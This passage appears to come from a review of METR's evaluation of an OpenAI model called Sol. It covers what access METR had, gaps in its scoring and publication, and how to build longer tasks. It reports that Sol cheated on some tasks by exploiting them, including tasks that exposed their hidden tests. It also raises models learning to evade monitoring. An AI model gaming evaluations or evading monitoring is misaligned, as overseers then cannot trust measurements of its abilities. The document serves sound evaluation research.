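| Reasoning | Unedited reasoning text | What Sol recognised without writing it down |
| Deeper access | METR listed no token probabilities, fine-tuning or activations | Whether Sol could have solved honestly the tasks on which it cheated |
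| Harness | OpenAI's setup guide for Codex | How far the time horizon depended on the harness |
| Information | Benchmark scores, incident reports and answers to a questionnaire | Which benchmarks OpenAI had shared |
| Scoring | Results under three scoring rules, with intervals for two | Which rule should count |
| Decision score | METR published none | What time horizon would have changed its judgement |
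| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the text | What METR would have written without that review |

METR had most of the model access in Level 1 and was unusually open about its results. It published all three estimates, which kept readers from mistaking the lowest, about 11 hours, for a firm measurement.

Some of the gaps would have been easy to close. METR could have published its testing dates and named a decision score in advance, and OpenAI could have let it identify the benchmarks. With more time, METR might have fixed the tasks that Sol exploited and run them again. Fine-tuning might have discouraged the cheating and shown whether Sol could do the same work honestly, although the training could also have changed its abilities. METR says that evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether future models are learning to evade monitoring.

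METR had to build longer and more secure tasks for its suite, which takes months of work between evaluations. No form of access to the model could have replaced that work. A model's activations don't reveal how long a task it can complete, and more attempts at tasks it already solves would only have added successes. Access also wouldn't have stopped a task from exposing its hidden tests. Developers could help by paying for new tasks or by contributing long ones from their own research. They would have to keep contributed tasks out of training, and evaluators would need to choose which ones to use, since a developer could otherwise select tasks that put its model on whichever side of a threshold the developer preferred.
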